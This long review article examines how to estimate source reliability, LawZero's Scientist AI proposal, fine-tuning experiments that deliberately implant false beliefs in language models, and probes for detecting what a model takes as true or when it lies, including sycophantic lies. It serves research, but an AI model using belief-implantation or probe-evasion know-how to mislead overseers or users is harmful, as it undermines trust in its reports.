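The formula needs three sources because, with only A and B, the figure of 0.48 would fit accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%. All three must be better or worse than guessing, since a source that guesses has a score of zero and its agreement with the others can't be used to estimate their accuracy. The formula also needs enough claims to estimate the agreement rates, and each source's reliability must stay the same from claim to claim. Even when these conditions hold, the repeated procedure can settle on a poor solution, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* notes that the quality of the solution is hard to predict in general.

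Independence is the condition that web text is most likely to violate. Suppose C, D and E all copy a press agency that is right 60% of the time, while A investigates independently and is right 80% of the time. C, D and E always agree, so the formula puts their accuracy at 100%. A agrees with them on 56% of claims, so the formula puts A's accuracy at 56%. The method has found a hidden variable that explains the answers very well, but this variable is what the agency reported rather than what is true.

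Independent sources can also be wrong together when a claim is difficult. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* describes an extension that gives each question its own number, in addition to each worker's ability. This relaxes the assumption that a worker is equally reliable on every question, but it does not detect copying.

### When every source could be wrong

The equation s(A)² = 0.64 has a second solution, s(A) = −0.8. This makes the scores of B and C negative too, and gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. These fit the table as well as 90%, 80% and 70% do. For example, all three sources agree when they are all right or all wrong, and swapping the probabilities of those two cases leaves the total at 51%.

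The same symmetry exists when error rates differ between true and false claims. In the newspaper example, the original model has a prior of 0.3, with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 that a newspaper prints a true or a false claim. Now swap everything, so that the prior is 0.7 and newspapers print true claims with probability 0.2 and false ones with probability 0.9. The probability of three reports is

- 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.224 in the original model, and
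- 0.7 × 0.2³ + 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.224 in the swapped one.

The two models also give the same probability to every other combination of reports and silences, so data from more newspapers and on more claims will not help to choose between them. But after three reports, the probability that the drug damages the liver is 0.975 under the first model and 0.025 under the second.

A direct measurement can show which solution is more likely. When A, B and C all agree, they are right 98.8% of the time under the first solution and 1.2% under the second. If both solutions seemed equally likely beforehand, one reliable laboratory test confirming an answer all three gave raises the probability of the first solution to 98.8%. A checkable prediction provides the same kind of evidence once the outcome is known.

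A prior can also decide between the two solutions. If medical records show that about 30% of similar drugs damage the liver, the swapped model is wrong because it requires 70%. Alternatively, the learner can assume that sources are right more often than wrong. Starting from the majority vote has a similar effect, whereas starting from the minority answers would lead the procedure to 10%, 20% and 30%. The assumption is reasonable for everyday matters that people can see for themselves, but it selects the wrong solution for a popular misconception.

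A source's measured reliability on one subject may not carry over to another. A newspaper can be accurate about football results and still slant its stories about a company that advertises in it. If reliability on each of ten subjects is a separate unknown, 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of "right" and "wrong" fit the same reports, so each subject needs its own check or a prior that links it to the others.

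Biased scores have a similar problem. In the earlier example, the recruiters all deduct five points from women. We can treat each score as a recruiter's statement and the applicant's merit as a latent variable, so the model can represent the deduction. But the scores fit equally well if the recruiters are fair and the women's merit is five points lower on average. Scores from more recruiters with the same bias can't separate these explanations, but a measure of later job performance could if it doesn't have that bias too.

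### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues want to build a general-purpose system, called the Scientist AI, on this principle. They are developing it at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might give a probability of 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

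Before training, a sorting step called contextualisation turns every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements become factual observations. Everything else becomes a communication act, with its source, venue and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Such a record can be true even when the statement it reports is false. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example in *The Scientist AI* that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth. Greetings and expressions of taste, which are neither true nor false, can be stored in the same way.

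The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given a prior and all the records:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement, x is any context the user supplies, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. In the newspaper example, the target after three independent reports is 0.975, even if the drug turns out to be harmless. The Predictor is therefore supposed to learn what the evidence supports, which can be wrong.

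Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a large dataset. A second component, the Explainer, therefore proposes a few latent statements that might matter, such as "the drug damages the liver" and "two of the newspapers copied the first". The Predictor estimates how likely they are, and the system averages over the possibilities. If the Predictor estimates the chance of copying at 0.5 given the reports, the answer is 0.5 × 0.975 + 0.5 × 0.66, or about 0.82.

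When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among its latent statements. Outside science and mathematics, almost every record will be a communication act, so without this rule the Predictor would get little training in judging whether anything is true. It might then treat a question about the world as a question about what people would write.

The sorting step carries some risk, because factual observations are certain under the posterior, so later evidence can't overturn them. Bengio and colleagues therefore store a record as a communication act by default. But the boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although it is a conclusion from many studies rather than a measurement, computation or proof. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues treat communicated scientific theories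 as communication acts. Most measurements also reach a dataset through somebody's report, and fraudulent trial results look like any other measurements.

### Will the facts dominate the explanation?

The proposal depends on an assumption that Bengio and colleagues call factual latent dominance. With enough data, they expect that the causal models with the highest posterior probability will typically give facts about the world a central role in explaining what people say. They offer three reasons:

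- People's beliefs are usually caused by the state of the world, so a model that includes the facts should predict their statements better.
- A single fact can explain statements by many people in many contexts, which makes for a shorter description than explaining each statement separately.
- Facts constrain one another. Two people can make contradictory claims, and both records will be correct, but the claims can't both be true.

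The newspaper example supports part of this argument. If each newspaper printed the claim independently at its overall rate of 0.41, the chance of three reports would be 0.41³, or 0.07. Adding a hidden fact that influences all three raises it to 0.22, so a model with a common cause fits the data better. But that cause could just as well be a press agency or a widespread belief. For a common misconception, "people believe this" predicts what people write better than "this is true" does. Bengio and colleagues accept that such variables may also appear in the model. Accuracy depends on whether the variable named "the drug damages the liver" ends up representing the state of the liver or public opinion.

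They expect the right meaning to fit best because the same words appear in many paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical arguments. A variable with the wrong meaning should fail to fit some of them. Logic can also rule out that every source is wrong. Suppose the sources report that a drug damages an organ but deny that it damages the liver. If all these reports were false, the drug would damage the liver without damaging any organ, which is impossible.

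This is a good argument for subjects where claims have many measurable consequences. A drug that damages the liver will change blood tests, hospital admissions and autopsy results. The argument is much weaker for people's motives, private conversations or historical events that left no physical trace, where nearly all the evidence is what people wrote. Logic doesn't help much there, because a false story can be consistent. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to report that it is uncertain in such cases, but they have not shown that a trained one would. They present factual latent dominance as a premise to test rather than a proven result. They also say they have only partly solved the related problem of getting a system to reveal everything it has learned.

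Fornasiere and colleagues imagine that someone floods the internet with the claim that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, and each copy would make it more likely to do so. With sorted data, they argue, the copies would mainly teach the model about the people who make the claim.

That is true only if the model also infers that the copies have a common cause. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of one in a million, and the model treats each copy as an independent report that multiplies the odds by 4.5. Ten copies multiply the odds by 3.4 million, which raises the probability to 77%. Labelling each copy as a communication act does not change this calculation, but the labels record sources and dates, which the model can use to infer who copied whom. For a fact as well supported as the shape of the Earth, direct measurements would outweigh the copies, but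 many false claims concern matters that nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has deliberately selected the data to mislead the system, and they do not analyse such attacks.

### What remains to be built and tested

Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for the sorting step. A working version would have to handle unsigned posts, irony, fiction, and newspapers that quote a doctor who is quoting a study. Developers would probably use a language model for this, whose biases could affect which records count as facts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that sorting may introduce rare errors, and recommend checks on data quality and more cautious predictions.

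Bengio and colleagues also describe how to test the assumptions. Researchers could ask a trained system whether a claim is true and whether someone would assert it, and see whether the answers differ when they should. They could also reword or translate a claim and check that its probability stays the same. The most informative tests would cover subjects where the training data contained almost only communication acts. Testing the full design means training a new system, because the design does not start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on sorted data could provide earlier evidence.

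LawZero does not yet seem to have published a test of the sorting step. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and they are evaluating each component at increasing scale. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The closest evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers train ordinary language models on false claims labelled as false.

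## Do models trained on flagged claims keep the flag?

Models trained on flagged claims usually do not keep the flag. After training on documents that say a claim is false, language models tend to answer questions as if it were true, although they interpret the same warning correctly when it is in their prompt. Models can learn to absorb more from one source than from another, but in the clearest demonstration the training data rewarded this.

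Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Little of it comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

### Learning which tag to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases and included short definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings, so neither could have a meaning from earlier training.

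| Stage | Tag | Definition | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, the answers always matched the definitions with the reliable tag and never matched those with the unreliable one. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them itself. Absorbing "xyz is Cleopatra" helped it predict the answers about xyz, while absorbing "abc is Socrates" made its predictions about abc worse.

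The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. When the researchers asked about these people, the model's answers matched definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the other tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the training error was nearly the same for both tags. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

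The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias. In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers expected this because the task requires knowing, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. Larger models may therefore do better because they know more facts, not because they are better at judging sources.

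The tags also worked when they were only 95% accurate. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, so a source with a good record can pass on its errors.

In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had not seen before. When asked directly for names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag, even though that tag's good record had given it an advantage over the unreliable one. When the researchers merged the two stages into a single training run, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. They don't know why the order of training matters.

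The main effect has a partial explanation. Each training example has a gradient, which is the direction to change the model's weights so that it predicts that example better. After the first stage, the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag was more similar to the gradients of questions about the same person, so learning the definition also improved the answers. It is unclear what produced this similarity.

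The model did not seem to retrieve the tag when it answered. A simple classifier could not predict which tag had introduced the alias from the model's internal activity during a question. So the tag affected how much the model learned, but there was no sign that the model stored the source of the information.

### Claims marked as false

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested flags written in plain words. They fine-tuned a model on documents that contained invented claims, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, along with repeated warnings that the claims were false. The share of answers that treated the claims as true rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterwards. Training without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. The same model understood the warnings when the documents were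 in its prompt.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes some of this material, including discussion threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility, placed between passages where the whole story is labelled as imaginary.

Other qualifiers, such as labelling the story as fiction, fail in a similar way. The exception is a negation inside the sentence that makes the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the race". The problem also affects behaviour. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues found that a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the misbehaviour almost as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels.

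According to Penman's summary, Mayne and colleagues explain this by a bias in training towards representing the claims as true. A model can in principle learn the documents and respect the warnings, but further training eventually moves it away from this solution.

The training objective doesn't prevent this because a model can predict the words of a flagged document equally well by learning that Sheeran won or by learning that documents with this kind of warning say he won. The two differ only when someone later asks about the race without the warning. A sentence like "Sheeran did not win" is different because a model that has learned that he won will be bad at predicting the word "not", which probably explains the exception. Penman suggests another possible factor, that the warning makes up only a small share of the words in each document.

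### How deeply models hold implanted claims

A high rate of wrong answers does not show how firmly a model holds a claim, since it might only be repeating phrases from its training documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this by implanting false claims on purpose, which researchers sometimes do to set up safety tests. For each of 24 claims, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They measured three things:

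- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write the code for a smart oven.
- **Robustness** is whether the model keeps to the claim under pressure, for instance when told that it has just been fine-tuned on something false, or during a four-turn debate with another model.
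- **Internal representation** is whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

Fine-tuning on documents did well on all three measures for most claims. Putting a claim in the prompt also made the model use it in related tasks, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Longer reasoning had almost no effect on a fine-tuned reasoning model, which reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

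Models were less consistent about claims that contradict basic knowledge, and could seem to believe such a claim on one kind of question but reject it on another. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Slocum and colleagues also tried adding warnings. One version put a note at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another also listed the false parts. These notes reduced belief only in the claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Yet a model easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when asked.

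One kind of flag worked. The researchers replaced the documents with example chats that each began with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. After this training, the model did not believe the claims when the instruction was removed. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it treats as true. The same kind of instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not reliably prevent it.

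In this experiment, the apparent credibility of the source made little difference. The researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The model learned the claims about equally well in each case, even though it must have seen many of the famous names during pretraining. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some measures, but it also changed much else about the documents.

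### Why a random tag can work when a warning fails

The results on tags and on warnings are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared how much a model absorbed from two sources. Even in their first stage, the model partly absorbed the unreliable definitions, although this made its answers slightly worse. Mayne and colleagues measured whether a warning stops a model from absorbing a claim at all. A flag could slow learning from one source and still fail to block a claim that appears in thousands of documents.

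The more important difference is that, in the first stage, a model that ignored the unreliable tag and believed those definitions made more errors on the questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this as a model inferring how reliable a source is from outcomes described elsewhere in its training data. A document about Sheeran may include a warning that the story is false, but if ignoring the warning makes no other training example harder to predict, the training objective does little to make the model heed it.

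A side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues fits this explanation. They skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the two tags, so the model could rely only on the ordinary meaning of the words. Questions that asked directly for names showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better. Questions about the people's attributes, such as the country where they lived, showed no such advantage.

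A plan that relies on labelling sources should therefore include examples where using the label improves the model's predictions. For instance, a developer could train a model on many labelled claims and measurements showing which were true, then check whether it treats new labelled claims correctly. The tag experiment did this with aliases, but real sources are much harder because they may need separate checks on each subject.

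The model would also learn which sources agree with the rest of its data, whether or not they are accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that it could therefore treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable if they appear often enough. The Dawid and Skene method has the same weakness when several sources copy one press agency.

### Editing the gradient instead of the text

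If the training objective doesn't account for the warning, a developer can try to change more directly what the model learns from each document. Penman's method, called Goggles, edits the gradient and leaves the text unchanged. It works with a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Small networks attached to the adapter take the signals that pass through it during training as input and add a correction to the gradient.

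These networks first have to learn which corrections to make:

1. Ask the original model questions about an invented subject, with a prompt saying that the material is fictional. Save its answers as the target.
2. Train a fresh adapter on documents about the subject, without any warning, while Goggles edits the gradient.
3. Ask the newly trained model the same questions, without the prompt, and adjust Goggles so that its answers move closer to the target.
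4. Repeat this for about 4,000 subjects, and include unrelated questions on which the answers should stay the same.

After that, Goggles stays fixed, and a developer can apply it to new documents. Penman tested it on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The table shows the share of answers that treated the invented content as false.

| Training | Sheeran | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
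|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without warnings, using Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Penman summarises the improvement as a rise from about 9% with warnings to about 91% with Goggles. The Goggles figures in the table average 88%, so the 91% figure may include a second version of the method, described below. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness did not fall noticeably. The effect also lasted through 656 training steps on the Sheeran and dentist documents, while models trained without Goggles drifted towards treating the claims as true.

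The second version taught the model that the documents were test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. When the model rejected the claims about the dentist, it gave this origin in 79% of its answers, and never in answers to neutral questions. This is the best sign in these experiments that a model can keep information about a source as well as doubt about a claim. For Sheeran the figure was only 10%, on a more mixed set of questions.

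Training Goggles took about 190 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors, and a developer has to repeat this for each base model, adapter design and kind of label. Penman reports that the model does not pick up the label if it is later trained on the documents at a lower learning rate than the one used to train Goggles. But the two long runs used a tenth of that rate and still worked, though they were evaluated with only five questions per claim. All the results come from one model and one independent researcher, so they need replication.

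A simpler alternative to Goggles trains the model on the documents while also training it to match the answers the original model gave when told the material was fictional. It did about as well as Goggles on Sheeran and better on the dentist, but it requires new questions and answers for every subject, which Goggles does not.

Either way, somebody has to decide beforehand which documents are false. Penman applied Goggles only to the planted documents and let the model learn normally from the rest. That suits a developer who wants to train safely on known falsehoods. It does not help much with a newspaper report that may or may not be true, which is the usual case when data are biased.

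### Named sources in a prompt

Models keep track of a claim's source much better when the claim is in their prompt than when they have been fine-tuned on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from. A model fine-tuned on documents about the fact presented it as its own knowledge. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop crediting the prompt. After training on documents about 10,000 facts, each with the relevant fact in the prompt, the model used new facts from its prompt without crediting the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%.

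Naming a source is easier for a model than giving it the right weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. All three hints made the suggested answer more likely. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly equal effects.

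For two of the models, they also stated how accurate the source was. Suppose it is right with probability r on questions with four options, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r).

A source that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by 7. One that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing and should leave the odds unchanged, and one that is never right should reduce them to zero. But both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer when the source was 25% accurate, and even when it was never right. Warnings not to trust a source weakened the effect without removing it. The models responded correctly when a hint explicitly ruled out an option, so they could use negative information in that form.

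These models had only about two to three billion parameters. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they made sensible use of a track record. The prompt described two villagers who had forecast a river's level for 20 weeks, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models rated a new river forecast 15 to 41 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the other one did.

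This trust depended on the kind of claim. On hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, the better forecaster had an advantage of 18 to 30 points in five of the models. On claims that spirits had caused the same events, the advantage was at most 6 points in any model. The distinction is reasonable because skill at forecasting rivers is weak evidence of knowledge about spirits, but it is less clear why that skill should count for so much on the causes of a fever.

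Other tests measure only how models react to a source's title. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that attributing an opinion to experts affected models' answers. The researchers had decided at random whether the opinion was correct, so the results do not show whether models give the label the right weight. Guan found that the effect of a title can also depend on the wording. The models mostly gave vague spiritual statements more credit when they came from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, whereas people preferred the scientist.

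### What this leaves open about pretraining

A model might learn to use source labels better if its training data included them from the start. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers usually pretrain models on text without source information, so a model can distinguish sources mainly by style. It also often processes only one document at a time, which makes it harder to compare what two sources say about the same subject. Some researchers have trained models on text labelled with web domains or document identifiers, but *The SMeL Test* describes these models as small proofs of concept.

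Krasheninnikov and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a much smaller model, trained from scratch on definitions and questions about numbers. It again absorbed more from definitions with the reliable tag, although the effect was weak. The effect therefore does not depend on what a model has already learned from ordinary text, but an artificial task with numbers is weak evidence of how a large model would treat millions of real sources.

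Fine-tuning experiments may also make the problem look worse than it would be in pretraining. They give the model thousands of documents that agree on one false story, usually with nothing that contradicts it. General web text contains corrections, rival accounts and descriptions of the real event, so a model that ignored warnings might make more prediction errors in pretraining. For example, many texts describe Hogwarts as if it were real, but many others say outright that it comes from a novel, and ordinary models can tell that it is fictional. However, few false claims on the web receive that much correction.

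The Scientist AI would be trained from the start on data that records who made each claim. These experiments used different data and a different training target, so their results do not rule it out, but they make it risky to assume that a model will use the labels merely because it can read them. Negation does work when it is part of the same sentence as the claim, which is encouraging because a record such as "the agency said that the drug is safe" also puts the source and the claim in one sentence. Unlike a negation, however, such a record leaves open whether the claim is true.

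## Can probes separate what a model takes as true from what it was told?

Probes can only partly separate what a model takes as true from what it was told. They can often detect from a model's internal activity whether a simple statement is true, and whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. But a truth probe can also pick up a character's opinion or the answer the model has just given. Researchers will notice this only if they test cases where that opinion or answer is wrong.

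### What a linear probe measures

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, x, and computes

p = σ(θ · x + b).

Here θ holds one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. To train a truth probe, researchers usually record the model's activity on statements labelled true or false, then adjust θ and b until p matches the labels. The model does not change. The weights θ define a direction, and the probe measures how far the model's activity lies along it.

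If the probe works on new statements, the model's activity contains information about whether they are true, or about something that correlates with truth in the data. Like any other classifier, a probe can learn such shortcuts. Even if the information is there, the model might not use it.

### Looking for truth without labels

Labels come from people, so a probe trained on them can inherit people's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and looks for a probe whose outputs for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, behave like probabilities of being true. For each pair, the loss is

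[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term is smaller when one of the two is close to zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Before training, the method subtracts the average activity for the "Yes" texts from the activity for each one, and does the same for "No", so that the probe does not just detect the last word.

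Swapping true and false leaves the loss almost unchanged. Similarly, the Dawid and Skene method cannot distinguish reliable sources from reliably wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore scored the probes by whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common. Probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

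They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this result if the probe separates what a model takes as true from what its prompt suggests. But the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

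### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised the central objection a year later in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, so the loss does not favour truth over other such properties. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. If it does, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text, and otherwise the reverse. The loss is zero because the two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always zero.

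The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, most of them with Chinchilla, the language model from the passive-learning tests. The task was to judge whether a film review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting point, instead detected the added word perfectly.

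In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review, and asked for the model's own view. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected only whether the final "positive" or "negative" matched the one earlier in the prompt.

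This explanation works less well for their next experiment, where Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text in question. She had sorted example texts by topic, correctly except for those about companies, which she always mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. Two other methods that use no labels remained accurate, so the problem affected fewer methods than when Alice stated her opinion.

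Adding more consistency conditions would probably not solve this problem, because a model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what different groups believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. For example, someone who thinks a drug is safe will also deny that it is dangerous. The Scientist AI proposal faces the same difficulty when a variable for public opinion explains the data as well as a variable for the facts.

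### How far do labelled truth probes carry over?

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to labelled data but used only simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The direction θ of their simplest probe is the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters), probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words.

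The probes might have been detecting likely text instead of true text. To check this, Marks and Tegmark used negated statements, where likely text is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some of these datasets. More recently, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted truth from the wording alone with close to chance accuracy on most of the same datasets, so wording does not explain the result either.

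The probes generalized better when they were trained on statements together with their opposites. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both associate Paris with France, so a probe that relies on that association will fail on half the training data. Invariance methods benefit for the same reason from environments in which a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

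Because the statements were uncontroversial, Marks and Tegmark could not tell whether the direction stood for "true" or "commonly believed". For biased data, this distinction matters most. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent the two separately. It reports a direction that separates falsehoods people believed in a past era from other falsehoods and is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. But the paper warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

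Other recent studies have found limits to how far the probes carry over:

- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of layer matters. In layers 4 to 10, probes that were almost perfect on simple facts reversed true and false on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both.
- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Each worked well on the other kinds, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which agree with the user. The two kinds of probe carried over to each other better in models without chatbot training, which suggests that this training pushed them apart.
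- *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer and left it unchanged while the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept. It may therefore reflect the model's current answer more than a settled view of the facts.

A probe's training examples can also make truth and instructions impossible to separate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the model always complies with instructions about which answer to give, a probe trained on those cases can't distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, though it will still look accurate on new examples of the same type. After training on mixed contexts where the true and prescribed answers differed, the probe recovered the truth perfectly in the model's final layer. This required more training data and labelled examples where the answers conflicted, and the study has not yet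 extended the result to other tasks.

To test a probe for belief, researchers also need to decide what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently across five samples when acting as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It keeps only questions where that answer is correct. This makes sense for detecting lies, but it means belief and truth always coincide in the test. A probe for a model's beliefs should classify a false claim as true if the model has come to believe it, as models seem to have done with most of the claims Slocum and colleagues implanted.

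### Changing the represented value

A causal test of a probe changes the model's activity along the probe's direction and checks whether its answers change as well. Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about Spanish words. The prompt gave two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, and the model had to label a third statement. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The effect of making false statements look true is then

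(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the change raises D for false statements to 0.42. The effect is then 1.02/1.2 = 0.85, where 1 would mean that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. The table shows some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear probe.

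| Training data | Type of probe | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two types of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well but had very different effects, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much its direction affects the model's judgements. The direction in the last row came from text that made no factual claims, yet it still changed those judgements. This may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely ones, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among their unanswered questions.

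A belief should also affect more than true-or-false labels. A model that takes "carne" to mean "goat", for example, should use that meaning when it translates a menu. The experiment showed that the direction influences true-or-false judgements, but it did not test whether the direction affects other tasks as a belief would.

### Did the answer come from the prompt or from training?

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify where a model's answer came from rather than whether it was true. They took Wikipedia passages and chose a name in each, such as that of a person or a town. They asked the model for the name in three ways without showing it the passage. If it could answer, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read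 it. Each example therefore had only one available source for the answer, and the passage never contradicted what the model knew.

This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Linear probes that combined several layers had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96, averaged over the two sources. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed some of the answer but not most of it. Without further training, the probes were 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions.

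When the model knew an answer that also appeared in a relevant passage, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the prompt, which suggests it was not just detecting whether the model knew the fact. It also did more than detect the presence of a passage, since it attributed 92% of answers to training when the passage was irrelevant. In the hardest test, where an unrelated passage contained the correct answer, accuracy fell to 72% for the linear probe and 54% for a more flexible one. Both therefore seem to rely partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt.

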